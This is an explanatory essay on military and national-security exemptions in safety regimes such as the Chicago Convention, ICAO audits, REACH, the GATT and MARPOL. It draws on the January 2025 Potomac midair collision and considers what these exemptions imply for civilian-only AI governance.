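# Military and national-security exemptions in international safety rules, and what they imply for AI

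## What a military exemption is and why states ask for one

In everyday use, a military exemption is a provision that frees the armed forces or intelligence services from a safety rule that binds others doing the same thing. Nearly all the international rules for aircraft, nuclear plants, chemicals and traded goods have one in some form. Lawyers use "exemption" for only one of these forms, so "carve-out" is the better general term.

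The Royal Air Force's Voyager tankers, for example, are Airbus A330-200s, a type that airlines fly on long-haul routes, and a private company, AirTanker, supplies them. Eight of the nine aircraft in the core fleet are on the military register, according to AirTanker's *Military flying*, and the ninth is on the civil one. The ninth carries soldiers, contractors and civilians from RAF Brize Norton to the Falkland Islands. On that route, according to AirTanker's *Civil Flying*, the company operates under the same regulatory and safety requirements as civil airlines.

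If one of the other eight flew that route with the same passengers, it would be exempt from nearly all of *The Air Navigation Order 2016*, which contains most of Britain's civil flying rules. Apart from a few listed articles, "nothing in this Order applies to or in relation to any military aircraft". The exemption makes a practical difference. FlightGlobal's *AirTanker performs first airline operations* (2013) reports that AirTanker needed an air operator's certificate before it could carry troops to Cyprus in a civil-registered Voyager in January 2013, and that it received one after a test flight to Reykjavik for the Civil Aviation Authority. Two military-registered Voyagers were already operating without a certificate.

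Military aircraft are still regulated. Britain has a separate military air-safety regulator, whose *RA1160* covers civilian-owned or civilian-operated aircraft on the military register. Each activity gets an operating category, which determines who manages the risk to life, who keeps the aircraft airworthy and how accountability is divided between the Ministry of Defence and the contractor. The standards may be as strict as the civil ones, or stricter, but the defence establishment writes them and checks compliance with them. The international system that oversees civil regulators has no role.

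### How countries harmonize safety rules

Harmonization means bringing different countries' safety rules to a common standard, usually through a treaty or an international standards body. In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regards these standards as "presumptively binding" on the members. ICAO does not license pilots or inspect airlines itself. Each state has to write the standards into its own law and set up a regulator to enforce them, so the regulator is the body that needs checking.

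ICAO does this through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which had reached 187 member states by January 2025. The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working regulator. Five concern what a state has set up: a basic aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with money and staff, qualified inspectors, and technical guidance for them. The other three concern what it does with all this: licensing, continuing surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems once somebody has found them. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, and the state's score is a simple fraction:

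effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies 450 of 600 applicable questions scores 75%. The state has to prove compliance, so if the auditors cannot get enough evidence, they issue a finding and the score falls. If a regulator lets an operator carry on below the minimum requirements and the risk to international aviation is immediate, ICAO declares a Significant Safety Concern and gives the details to every member state.

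ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67% for the audits of 2022 to 2024. States scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57.14%) and next lowest on surveillance (63.07%), both of which begin after the law has been passed. So even in civil aviation, where military secrecy is not an obstacle, common practice can fall some way short of a common standard.

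ICAO's audit gets most of its force from states with large markets, above all the United States. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* uses the same eight elements to assess a foreign country's regulator, rather than any single airline. It rates the country Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 1 country may seek routes to the United States or sell seats jointly with American carriers. Under a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA acts even before it issues a new rating. Once it notifies a country of a concern that calls for reassessment, it holds that country's US services at their current level and stops accepting the regulator's approvals and certificates under any bilateral safety agreement. The European Union keeps its own list of airlines that may not fly there, which had 154 names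 in June 2026 according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026).

The FAA finished a safety assessment of Mexico on 14 August 2026, and a downgrade from Category 1 would stop Mexican airlines from expanding their US routes, as one did in 2021, according to unomasuno's *FAA terminó la evaluación aérea de México, podría perder categoría 1* (2026). The assessors found 21 gaps, and The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) gives December as the deadline for closing them. El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reported that Mexico keeps Category 1 in the meantime and that a final ruling is due in February 2027.

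The FAA thinks the threat works. Its first assessments, in the early 1990s, found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators. By 2022, according to its notice in the Federal Register, 90% of the countries with a rating were in Category 1. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from the list when they have no air service to the United States and little contact with it. A country that fails and gives up on the American market is therefore eventually no longer counted. Still, the improvement is hard to dismiss, and countries have a clear incentive to meet the standards.

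The threat of losing commercial routes gives airlines and their regulators a reason to follow ICAO's standards. Air forces don't depend on those routes, so if the standards covered military transports, the threat would have little effect on defence ministries and enforcement would need a different incentive. The question arises for AI because *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization, modelled on ICAO, that would cover only civilian systems, while the most capable civilian models also have military value.

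### Kinds of carve-out

Carve-outs differ in who decides that the military may go its own way, when they decide it, and whether anyone else can check.

An exclusion appears in the scope clause of a treaty or law and puts an activity outside the rule from the start. The drafters decide this once, when they write the text, and the military never has to request or justify it afterward. The Chicago Convention treats state aircraft, including military ones, in this way. An outsider can dispute only whether a particular aircraft really is military. ICAO's auditors count a missing document as a failure when they assess a civil regulator, but a military covered by an exclusion faces no penalty for disclosing nothing.

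Under an exemption, the rule applies, but an authority releases somebody from it for a given use, normally before the use begins. The authority can refuse, attach conditions or set an expiry date, and it creates a record that a later minister or a court can examine. The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, lets member states exempt particular substances in this way where defence requires it.

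An exception gives a state a legal defence for breaking a rule that binds it. The state offers this defence when another state complains. A tribunal can examine the defence, but only after the state has acted and only if someone brings a case. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty on trade in goods, has a security exception of this sort.

The GATT's exception is also at least partly self-judging, which means that the state invoking it decides for itself whether its conditions are met. A tribunal can review whether a measure was necessary if the treaty permits measures "necessary" for security, but it can review much less if the treaty permits measures that the state "considers necessary". Governments disagree about how much a tribunal can still review in that case.

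A residual duty is a duty that still binds a party after an exclusion has freed it from the other rules. For example, the civil aviation rules do not cover military pilots, but those pilots must still have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. National law can also impose residual duties. When a civilian pilot flies a British military aircraft and no serving member of the forces is in command, a few articles of the Air Navigation Order still apply, including those against endangering people and property. A residual duty specifies what the operator must avoid and usually leaves the method to the operator, which makes it easy to accept and difficult to audit.

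| Regime | What the carve-out covers | Kind | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation (Chicago Convention) | State aircraft, including military ones | Exclusion by operator, with a residual duty | The drafters, in advance |
| Nuclear safety and security treaties | Military reactors and materials | Exclusion by facility or material | The drafters, in advance; each state then says which of its facilities are military |
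| EU chemicals law (REACH) | Particular substances needed for defence | Exemption by permission | A national authority, case by case |
| Trade law (GATT) | Measures to protect essential security interests | Exception, at least partly self-judging | The state that invokes it, when it acts; perhaps a tribunal later |
| AI laws | Systems for military or national-security purposes | Exclusion by purpose | The legislature, in advance; whoever builds or uses the system then states its purpose |

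### Why states ask for carve-outs

Governments usually argue for a military exemption first on grounds of sovereignty. Defence is the function they are least willing to share. Even the members of the European Union, who have pooled many other powers, wrote into their founding treaty that national security remains each state's sole responsibility. This argument concerns who decides the rule and has little to do with how strict the rule should be. A defence ministry can adopt the civil standard by its own order without giving up any authority. Britain does something close to this whenever it flies troops to the Falklands on the civil-registered Voyager aircraft.

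Secrecy is a more specific objection, and a strong one against inspection. ICAO requires each state's aviation law to give safety inspectors access to aircraft, operations, facilities, personnel and records. This is routine at an airline, but an air base's maintenance records alone would show a rival how many aircraft could fly tomorrow, and a list of unresolved defects would show which weaknesses to exploit. A state can still hold its forces to the common standard while keeping its records closed, but it cannot prove to others that it has done so.

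States also ask for exemptions because of operational need. The Voyager refuels fast jets in flight, which requires two aircraft to fly in close formation with a hose between them, and a rule written to keep airliners apart would forbid this. It also flies into theatres of war, on routes no civil regulator would approve. Nobody serious disputes these cases, but they do not show that a tanker crew needs less sleep than an airline crew, or that a cabin fire behaves differently on a military aircraft. Taken strictly, operational need supports a list of exemptions for named activities. Militaries reply that war can require activities that are not on the list, and that a commander cannot wait for a permit. This argument has some force in war, but less in peacetime, when most military flying takes place.

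States also fear that their rivals will not comply. If two air forces accept a common limit and neither can inspect the other, the one that complies may give the other an advantage. This is the classic problem of arms control, but it applies less fully to safety rules. A rule that prevents crashes mostly benefits the air force that follows it, whatever its neighbours do. The fear is reasonable where a safety rule reduces speed or capability, or where compliance requires disclosure, but it has little basis elsewhere.

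Each of these arguments would justify an exemption narrower than a blanket exclusion. Drafters often write the blanket exclusion anyway, probably because it spares them from negotiating the details with defence ministries, which could otherwise delay the whole treaty.

### Harm to outsiders and relabelling

One standing worry about military exemptions is that they can expose civilians to risks that only soldiers have accepted, or at least been ordered to accept. Military aircraft share the sky with airliners and fly over towns, and an accident at a military reactor would affect people outside the site. The exemption applies to the operator or the facility, but the damage can harm people who have no say in the military's standards and no access to its records. The usual remedy is a residual duty that still binds the military despite the exemption, and its effectiveness depends on whether anyone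 can enforce it.

The other worry is that people will relabel activities as "military" if doing so exempts them from costly rules. In aviation the label is fairly easy to change. *Defence Registration*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, lets aircraft transfer between registers, provided that none is on two at once, and the type of registration determines which defence rules apply. AirTanker has five further Voyagers that it can lease to airlines and that the Ministry of Defence may recall into military service at any time. None of this is evidence of abuse, and convenience can also favour civil registration. The Voyager on the Falklands run does a military job under civil rules, and AirTanker said it kept an aircraft on the civil register because this gave the RAF "guaranteed access and greater flexibility" compared with an ordinary charter.

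States can also classify information as a national-security matter while the activity it describes remains civilian. In September 2026 Mexico's civil aviation regulator refused a newspaper's requests for records of the American safety audits and for its correspondence with the FAA. It closed the audit records for five years on national-security grounds, according to El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026), although the audits concerned a civil authority's oversight of civil airlines. The refusal kept the records from Mexican passengers, but the FAA had its own findings and continued to press for corrections.

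## State aircraft under the Chicago Convention

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention (the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944) excludes military flying. Paragraph (a) limits the treaty to civil aircraft. Paragraph (b) classes aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. Paragraph (c) forbids a state aircraft to fly over or land in another country without that country's authorization. Paragraph (d) requires due regard for the safety of civil aircraft.

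ICAO's standards are annexes to the Chicago Convention, so they cover only civil aircraft. Whether an aircraft counts as a state aircraft, and is therefore excluded, depends on whom it is working for and what it is doing, and very little on how it is built. The same model of Airbus can be a civil or a state aircraft, as is the case with the RAF's Voyagers.

### From Paris to Chicago

European governments were separating public from private aircraft before the First World War. A diplomatic conference in Paris in 1910 defined a public aircraft as one in a state's service and under the orders of a commissioned official. The conference adopted no treaty, but its drafts shaped the Paris Convention of 1919. That convention classed as state aircraft all military aircraft and those "exclusively employed in State service, such as posts, customs, police". However, it treated all state aircraft except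 military, customs and police aircraft as private, including mail planes.

The 1919 treaty classed an aircraft as military if the armed forces had assigned one of their members to command it. *Freedom of overflight* (Stewart 2021) cites the Dutch jurist Daniel Goedhuis, who objected that this test ignored the aircraft itself. He argued that a military aircraft does not stop being military when a civilian takes command.

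The victors of the war had meanwhile tried to define military aircraft by their performance. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force, so they had to decide which German aircraft were civil. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) recounts that three committees of experts studied the question between 1919 and 1922. Each concluded that it was impossible to prevent civil aviation from being converted to military use without also harming civil aviation. The Allies' Supreme Council insisted on rules anyway, and the result was the "Nine Rules" of 1922.

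According to Milde (2008), in *"Rendition Flights" and International Air Law*, the rules classed as military any single-seater with an engine of more than 60 horsepower, and any aircraft that could exceed 170 km/h, climb above 4,000 metres fully loaded, or carry more than 600 kg. Germany soon protested that the Allies were flying civil aircraft over its territory that met these criteria, and the Allies eventually abandoned the rules. They failed because qualities such as speed, range and payload are useful in both bombers and airliners.

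At the Chicago conference in 1944, the United States proposed a treaty for civil aircraft only, which it defined as all aircraft except military, naval, customs and police aircraft. Canada wanted to keep the Paris wording. A subcommittee asked a drafting group under the American lawyer John Cobb Cooper to define "military aircraft". The group consulted the American and British military authorities at length and then produced Article 3, which does not define the term, and no official record explains why.

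Cooper partly explained this wording in 1949. The drafters knew it was vague, but they thought it more practical than earlier definitions. On Cooper's account, an aircraft's status depends on whether it is actually being used in military, customs or police services at the time.

### What a state aircraft gives up

A civil aircraft on a private or charter flight may cross another member state's territory, and stop there to refuel, without prior permission. Scheduled airlines do need permission, but most have blanket permission under a separate Transit Agreement, which had 133 member states in November 2020. Neither rule covers state aircraft. Their governments must apply for diplomatic clearance from each country on the route unless a standing arrangement covers the flight, as Stewart illustrates with a Romanian state aircraft bound for Spain.

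A country may ask the applicant for the purpose of the mission and details of any weapons or cameras on board. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, says the diplomatic note usually also gives the route and the passengers' names. Clearance from an air traffic controller is not normally enough. Governments want the exclusion partly for secrecy, but they have to disclose more to foreign governments before a state flight than a business jet's operator does.

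A state aircraft that enters another state's airspace without permission risks interception and a forced landing. It also lacks the explicit protection from attack that civil aircraft have. In 1984, the year after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, ICAO's members amended the Convention to say that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Milde, who once ran ICAO's legal bureau, thinks that shooting down a state aircraft in peacetime would still violate all humanitarian principles.

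In return, state aircraft get some immunity from search. A country's authorities may search a foreign civil aircraft when it lands and inspect its papers, but under customary international law they may not board a state aircraft without the captain's consent. A state aircraft that enters without permission cannot fully rely on this immunity.

Close allies can relax the requirement that state aircraft get permission to enter foreign airspace. Under a European Defence Agency arrangement, participating states give one another's military transports advance permission; 11 countries signed it in 2012, and 17 had done so by early 2019. State aircraft need no other state's permission to fly at home or over the high seas, so being excluded from the Convention places little burden on an air force that seldom enters foreign airspace.

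### Registration, ownership or function

Airline pilots pressed hardest for a clearer definition of state aircraft. A captain on an unusual charter could unknowingly command a state aircraft and so enter foreign airspace illegally. The pilots' international federation asked ICAO to examine the question in 1986 and again in 1989, when member states rejected the request by 25 votes to 21. The states agreed to a study in 1992, and ICAO's Council discussed the result in November 1993.

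Registration is the easiest test to apply, because anyone can read the marks on an aircraft. Pakistan's delegate favoured it, provided that others could challenge a misleading registration. But the government that benefits from an aircraft's classification also runs the register. Ownership is a worse test. Russia's delegate told the Council that all of Aeroflot's aircraft were officially "state" aircraft at the time, although they flew civil missions and Russia treated them as civil in practice.

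ICAO's Secretariat chose function. On its reading, registration, ownership and the rest matter only as evidence of how somebody is using the aircraft on a given flight. It listed eleven kinds of evidence:

- the cargo
- the owner
- how far the military, customs or police control the operation
- the passengers, and whether the public can book a seat
- the registration and markings
- secrecy, including whether the crew files a normal flight plan
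- the crew
- the operator
- the documents on board
- whether the route goes into or over a conflict zone
- customs clearance

The Secretariat gave the eleven points no fixed weights and said the list was not complete. Function fits the treaty's word "used" better than the other tests do, but outsiders often cannot observe it. AI laws that exclude systems by their purpose have the same problem. Two governments can also apply the list honestly and reach opposite answers. Some delegates welcomed this discretion. Argentina praised the treaty for leaving the choice to states, and Ecuador warned against any interpretation that might conflict with national law.

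The Secretariat reads "shall be deemed" in Article 3(b) as conclusive, so an aircraft in military, customs or police service is a state aircraft, and one in any other government service, such as firefighting or the post, is civil. Milde reads the phrase as a presumption that evidence can rebut. A fighter that delivers a rare serum to a foreign hospital could then count as civil, and a coastguard aircraft could be a state aircraft although the treaty does not list coastguards. The Venice Commission leans toward Milde on both points. The Secretariat has the better textual argument, since the drafters could have written "may be deemed" and the 1919 treaty had already treated other government aircraft as private. However, governments have not always followed the Secretariat's reading.

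EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in 41 European countries, combined two of the tests in a decision of 12 July 2001. The decision, quoted in SKYbrary's *State Aircraft* (2022), treats any aircraft on a military register, or identified as military within a civil one, as a state aircraft. Any other aircraft on a civil register counts as one when it is in military, customs or police service, but not when a government uses it for anything else. Officials can therefore settle many cases from the register and ask about function only for the rest. Under this rule, an aircraft on a military register is always a state aircraft, even on Milde's mercy flight.

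European Union law draws the line between civil and state aircraft differently in different rules. Its air traffic rules follow the Chicago categories, but its 2018 safety regulation also excludes search and rescue, firefighting, border control and coastguard flights. A coastguard aircraft can therefore count as civil under the air traffic rules on a flight that the safety regulation excludes. For emissions trading, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 8 June 2009* (2009) denies the military exemption to civil-registered aircraft even when the flight is military.

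### Hard cases

The tests give different answers for the same aircraft:

| Flight | Registration | Ownership | Function, as ICAO's Secretariat reads it | EUROCONTROL's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner chartered to carry only troops | Civil | Civil | State | State |
| Head of state's jet on a military register | State | State | Civil, unless the flight is a military service | State |
| Civil-registered jet on a secret security mission | Civil | Depends on who is behind the company | State | State |
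| Civil-registered public drone, shared by police and a mapping agency | Civil | State | State on police flights only | State on police flights only |

Chartered airliners often carry troops, since many countries have plans to call up airliners for military airlifts. If the forces take the whole aircraft, its use makes it a state aircraft, and it needs a clearance from each country on its route. If soldiers share the cabin with paying passengers, there is no good answer about its status. Canada's delegate told the Council in 1993 that the test of use was clear enough except for flights with a partly civil and partly state purpose. The 1999 Montreal Convention, on airlines' liability to passengers, lets a state opt out for flights on aircraft registered in or leased by that state if its military has reserved the whole capacity. That test is neater because a contract can prove the reservation.

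The civil-registered Voyager that flies to the Falklands is hard to classify. It follows civil rules, but its military purpose suggests that it is a state aircraft under EUROCONTROL's wording.

In two cases from the 1980s, a country that had forced down an airliner argued that it was a state aircraft, because that label weakened the other side's claim to protection. In October 1985 American fighters forced an EgyptAir airliner to land in Sicily. Egypt's government had chartered it to fly the suspected hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* to Tunis. The captain thought it was a civil charter, but the United States argued that it was a state aircraft, citing its state purpose, the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy of the flight. In February 1986 Israeli fighters forced down a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials to Damascus, and Israel also called it a state aircraft.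 Libya produced the aircraft's civil registration and airworthiness certificates. Several members of ICAO's Council doubted that it was civil, but the Council condemned Israel.

Article 3 does not mention aircraft that carry heads of state. Germany calls flights by senior officials "civil State flights" and treats them as civil under the Convention. ICAO's flight-plan codes also include one for head-of-state flights and another for military, customs and police flights. But an air force often operates a head of state's jet, and under EUROCONTROL's rule it is then a state aircraft. Croatian investigators took the opposite view after a US Air Force transport crashed at Dubrovnik in April 1996 with VIP passengers on board. They classed the aircraft as civil on the ground that the flight had no military purpose. Milde cites the case to show that a flight's purpose can matter more than the aircraft's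 markings.

**A civil-registered aircraft on a secret government flight.** After September 2001, news reports described American agencies secretly flying terrorism suspects to countries such as Syria and Egypt. The aircraft were executive jets with American civil registrations and no airline name, and one had changed its registration number several times. If registration determined status, all these flights would have been civil, with a right to cross other countries unannounced. Milde concluded that the jets were state aircraft because they were doing security work, and that flying them abroad without special authorization broke Article 3(c). The operators had also misdescribed the flights in their flight plans.

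The function test classifies the aircraft correctly here, but only if the person applying it already knows what the flight is for. Civil status carried one risk for the operators, since any country where they landed could have searched the aircraft and checked the passenger list. Milde advised governments to use that power.

A drone shared by police and a civil agency is a state aircraft when the police use it to watch a crowd in the morning, and a civil aircraft when the other agency uses it to map a flood that afternoon. Much of the Secretariat's evidence does not help distinguish the two flights, because the drone carries no crew or passengers and its owner and markings stay the same. The agency directing it does change, but that does not help classify a single flight that sends pictures to both agencies.

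Civil status also gives a drone fewer rights than a piloted aircraft. Article 8 requires special authorization for any pilotless aircraft to fly over foreign territory, even a civil one. Requests for this authorization are no longer rare. In a 2016 ICAO survey, 26 of the 61 countries that replied had received at least one from a foreign operator in the previous two years.

### Oversight, accidents and insurance

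Classifying an aircraft as a state aircraft ends ICAO's role in overseeing its safety, but ICAO's Secretariat pointed out that a country remains free to apply civil law to its state aircraft, or military law to only some of them. Poland and nine other states observed in ICAO's *State/Civil Aircraft Definition and its Impact on Aviation* (2015) that some national laws and some international bodies, including NATO and the EU, tended to apply civil safety standards to military aircraft carrying non-military passengers. This practice matches the risk better than the treaty does, since a civilian faces the same dangers in a military aircraft as in an airliner.

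Accident investigation depends more directly on whether an aircraft is classed as civil or state. When a civil aircraft crashes abroad with deaths or serious injuries, Article 26 requires the country where it came down to hold an inquiry, admit observers from the country of registration and send that country the findings. For a state aircraft, all of this is voluntary. Investigators followed ICAO's procedures after the 2010 crash that killed the Polish president, Lech Kaczyński, and other political and military leaders, but because so many of the victims were prominent, that case is weak evidence of what happens after a routine military accident.

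Experts disagree about whether an aircraft's status affects its insurance. Milde thought that confusion about status would cast doubt on the policies for the aircraft, for liability and for the crew's lives. The Secretariat's study, written about 15 years earlier, had treated the loss of cover as a matter for each contract, and Article 3 as irrelevant unless the policy mentioned it. Nearly all policies already excluded war losses, whatever the aircraft's status, and operators could usually buy that cover back for a higher premium. The Secretariat is probably right about private contracts, but legislation can still make insurance requirements depend on an aircraft's status. The EU's minimum insurance requirements for aircraft operators, for instance, use the Chicago Convention's distinction between state and civil aircraft.

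The 1952 Rome Convention, which covers damage that foreign aircraft cause on the ground, excludes military, customs and police aircraft, so people outside the aircraft can lose protection too. The main treaties on hijacking and sabotage from 1963 to 1971 exclude the same aircraft. If hijackers seized a chartered aircraft carrying troops, prosecutors might first have to argue about whether those treaties applied.

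### Have states used the label to escape civil rules?

In the best-documented abuse of the distinction between state and civil aircraft, operators passed off state flights as civil during secret transfers of suspects, because civil aircraft could pass without questions. A false claim of military status, by contrast, would mean losing overflight rights, which seems to discourage such claims on international routes. This deterrent needs no inspector, since each country on the route enforces it for its own reasons.

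On domestic flights, a government loses nothing by moving an aircraft to the military register, and it escapes ICAO's standards. None of the disputes that ICAO's Secretariat collected involved this kind of evasion, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since other governments have little reason to complain about flights that never leave the country. The EU makes one kind of relabelling harder by refusing to exempt civil-registered aircraft from emissions trading as military flights.

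Attempts to tighten the definition have failed. In 2015 the ten states led by Poland asked ICAO for more precise criteria and for rules on who decides an aircraft's status. The United States objected that consensus was very unlikely and cautioned against any effort to regulate state aircraft through ICAO (ICAO, *Determination of the Status of an Aircraft*, 2015). By Stewart's count, 55 member states, fewer than a third of the total, replied to a 2016 questionnaire, and only eight of them reported any concern. The respondents were governments, which benefit from the vagueness, rather than the pilots who had first complained about it. ICAO's Legal Committee then took the item off its work programme, reaffirmed the relevance of the 1993 study and recommended that states work out practical problems among themselves (ICAO, *Determination of the status of an aircraft*).

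## What exempt operators still owe to others

The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, but Article 3(d) still requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue regulations for their state aircraft. Treaties on ships impose stricter duties of this kind. How well such duties protect others depends partly on their wording, but more on whether anyone can notice a breach and act on it.

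### Due regard over the high seas

Article 3(d) binds governments when they write regulations for military flying, and it binds pilots only through those regulations. Each government owes the duty to the other parties to the Convention. The duty protects civil aircraft and the people on board, but not the crews of other countries' military aircraft. An airline or passenger who thinks a foreign air force has breached it has to persuade a government to complain.

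The duty matters most over the high seas, where no country is sovereign and so none can attach conditions to a clearance. One country provides air traffic services in each "flight information region" there. Civil aircraft must follow ICAO's rules and the controller's instructions, but state aircraft don't have to.

Maluf-Mas, writing in the *American University International Law Review*, describes how the United States applies the duty. Under a 2015 Defense Department instruction, military crews are to follow ICAO's procedures when practicable. On some sensitive missions, they may disregard the controller and take responsibility for staying clear of other aircraft, if they fly in clear weather or use radar. The controller and nearby airline crews may then not know the military aircraft is there, so avoiding a collision can depend on one crew's lookout.

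States have accepted a stricter duty than this in international straits, which are crowded. Under Article 39 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), state aircraft passing through a strait "normally comply" with ICAO's safety measures and must show due regard at all times. Military aircraft therefore follow the civil rules by default but may depart from them.

Governments disagree about what due regard forbids. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. The United States accused China of flying dangerously close, and China replied that intelligence flights within 200 nautical miles of its coast threatened its security. In March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone, which crashed into the Black Sea. The United States complained of unsafe manoeuvres, while Russia objected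 that the drone was flying with its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, off in an area Russia had set aside for military operations. Maluf-Mas cites both incidents in arguing that ICAO should define due regard, with standards for transponder use, contact with controllers and minimum distances.

These incidents are weaker evidence for that proposal than they look, because neither involved a civil aircraft. The two sides were arguing mainly about whether a coastal state may keep foreign spy planes away, and about the separate duty under the law of the sea to have due regard for other states' interests when using the high seas. A standard distance from airliners would not have settled either question. A dispute from December 2014 is more relevant to Article 3(d). Sweden complained that a Russian military aircraft with its transponder off had come close to an airliner south of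 Malmö, and Russia's defence ministry answered that the aircraft had stayed more than 70 km from the civil route. Each government relied on its own account of the flight, and no court or council decided between them.

Most such complaints probably end the same way. ICAO's auditors do not examine air forces, the military holds much of the evidence, and foreign courts generally have to respect a state's immunity. One government can bring a case against another before ICAO's Council, but this is slow. A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in July 2014, and the Council did not find Russia in breach of the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft until May 2025. That case followed 298 deaths and a long criminal investigation, and a near miss that hurt nobody would hardly justify the same effort.

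An ICAO definition of due regard would at least make breaches easier to identify. Each state now writes its own rules, which has led to "a wide diversity of military regulations", according to 2015 ICAO guidance quoted by Maluf-Mas. But the United States has already objected to regulating state aircraft through ICAO, and reconnaissance crews are unlikely to welcome a rule that makes them broadcast their position. Persuading states to publish their own due-regard instructions, as the United States does, would be easier and would still let others check whether a flight followed its own government's rules.

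### Warships and the pollution rules

The treaties against marine pollution also exclude warships, but they require more of states. Article 236 of the law of the sea convention exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other state vessels and aircraft on non-commercial service from its environmental provisions. Each state must still take measures to ensure that these vessels and aircraft act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable". Article 3(3) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, imposes nearly the same duty. Under both, the measures must not impair operations or operational capabilities.

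Due regard specifies who needs protection but not how to protect them. The warship clauses refer to an existing set of civil standards, so outsiders can compare a navy's conduct with written rules. For example, MARPOL forbids ships to dump plastic at sea, so if a frigate dumps it, the navy has to argue that keeping it on board was unreasonable or impracticable. This check is weak because the navy judges its own case and immunity keeps foreign port inspectors off the ship.

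In the United States, the duty became effective once Congress set a deadline. A 1987 Act gave the Navy five years to comply with MARPOL's rules on plastic waste. Navy ships had little room to store weeks of rubbish, so the Navy could not comply in time, and Congress moved the deadline to the end of 1998 for surface ships and 2008 for submarines. Spending on new equipment made compliance practicable. The Navy developed machines that compress and melt plastic into discs that a crew can keep on board.

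The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships. A government may vary certain details, such as the position of lights, where a vessel's special construction or purpose prevents full compliance, but the vessel must still comply as closely as possible. Naval officers follow the same right-of-way rules as merchant captains, since otherwise neither could predict what the other would do.

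Navies have kept more freedom over whether to broadcast their ships' positions. Most large merchant ships must carry a system that does this automatically, but warships are exempt. In 2017, two American destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The US Navy then told its ships to broadcast their positions in busy waters.

### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. The helicopter was on a training flight for one pilot's annual test with night-vision goggles. The fullest account is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot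 make rules.

Much of the public argument since then has been about ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second. Ground stations pick up the broadcast, as does any aircraft with a receiver, called ADS-B In. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, including the airspace around Washington's airport. Military aircraft may leave it off on sensitive government missions. A May 2024 agreement between the FAA and the Defense Department also let the department list aircraft that would not carry the equipment at all, because they were about to retire or because it would endanger their operations. This is an exemption rather than an exclusion, and as written it looks fairly narrow.

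The Army's own procedures made the exemption much wider. The brigade that flew the helicopter supports the continuity of government in an emergency, and it counted training flights to its mission sites or along its mission routes as sensitive, so a routine flying test qualified. The procedures also required crews not to change transponder modes in flight, so a crew that took off without the broadcast was supposed to continue without it, even beside a busy airport. The brigade's commander testified that changing modes kept a pilot's eyes inside the cockpit for too long, although according to the helicopter's manual it took two button presses.

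The crew seems to have ignored this instruction for the sake of safety. About eight minutes before the collision, the helicopter's transponder switched to the mode that should have started the ADS-B broadcast. It sent no data because two settings were wrong, and at least one had probably been wrong since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023. The direct cause was therefore a maintenance error, although Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash*, attributed the missing broadcast to security concerns, which explain the Army's policy. The Army had no routine check that would have found the error, and inspectors later found one of the same faults on several other helicopters in the battalion.

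The missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, the NTSB concluded. Controllers could already see the helicopter, because its transponder was replying to radar, and the airliner had no ADS-B In receiver. The airliner's collision-avoidance system picked up the same replies and warned the pilots of traffic 19 seconds before impact. Investigators simulated what other equipment would have done:

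| Equipment | First warning before impact | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance system fitted to the airliner | 19 seconds | Spoken warning gave no direction; no instruction to climb or descend at that height |
| Newer version of that system | About 27 seconds | Still no instruction to climb or descend at that height |
| ADS-B In with spoken alerts, in the airliner | 59 seconds | Gives the other aircraft's position, but no instruction to manoeuvre |
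| Tablet app carried by the helicopter's pilots | 48 seconds | Inaudible in their helmets; crews seldom watched it at low level |

That night, a receiver in the airliner would have helped more than a broadcast from the helicopter, although receivers work best when every aircraft transmits.

The NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA. The FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to the approach to one runway that a helicopter over the river's east bank, at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. It could not produce records of the annual reviews its own order required, and its controllers relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The helicopter's instructor twice reported seeing the airliner, but was probably looking at a different aircraft. When the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, one of the helicopter's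 pilots was pressing a microphone switch, which blocked the words. The helicopter was also too high. The collision happened at about 278 feet, and the helicopter's altimeters probably read about 100 feet low. Errors of that size were within the design tolerances, but the Army had not made sure its pilots knew about them.

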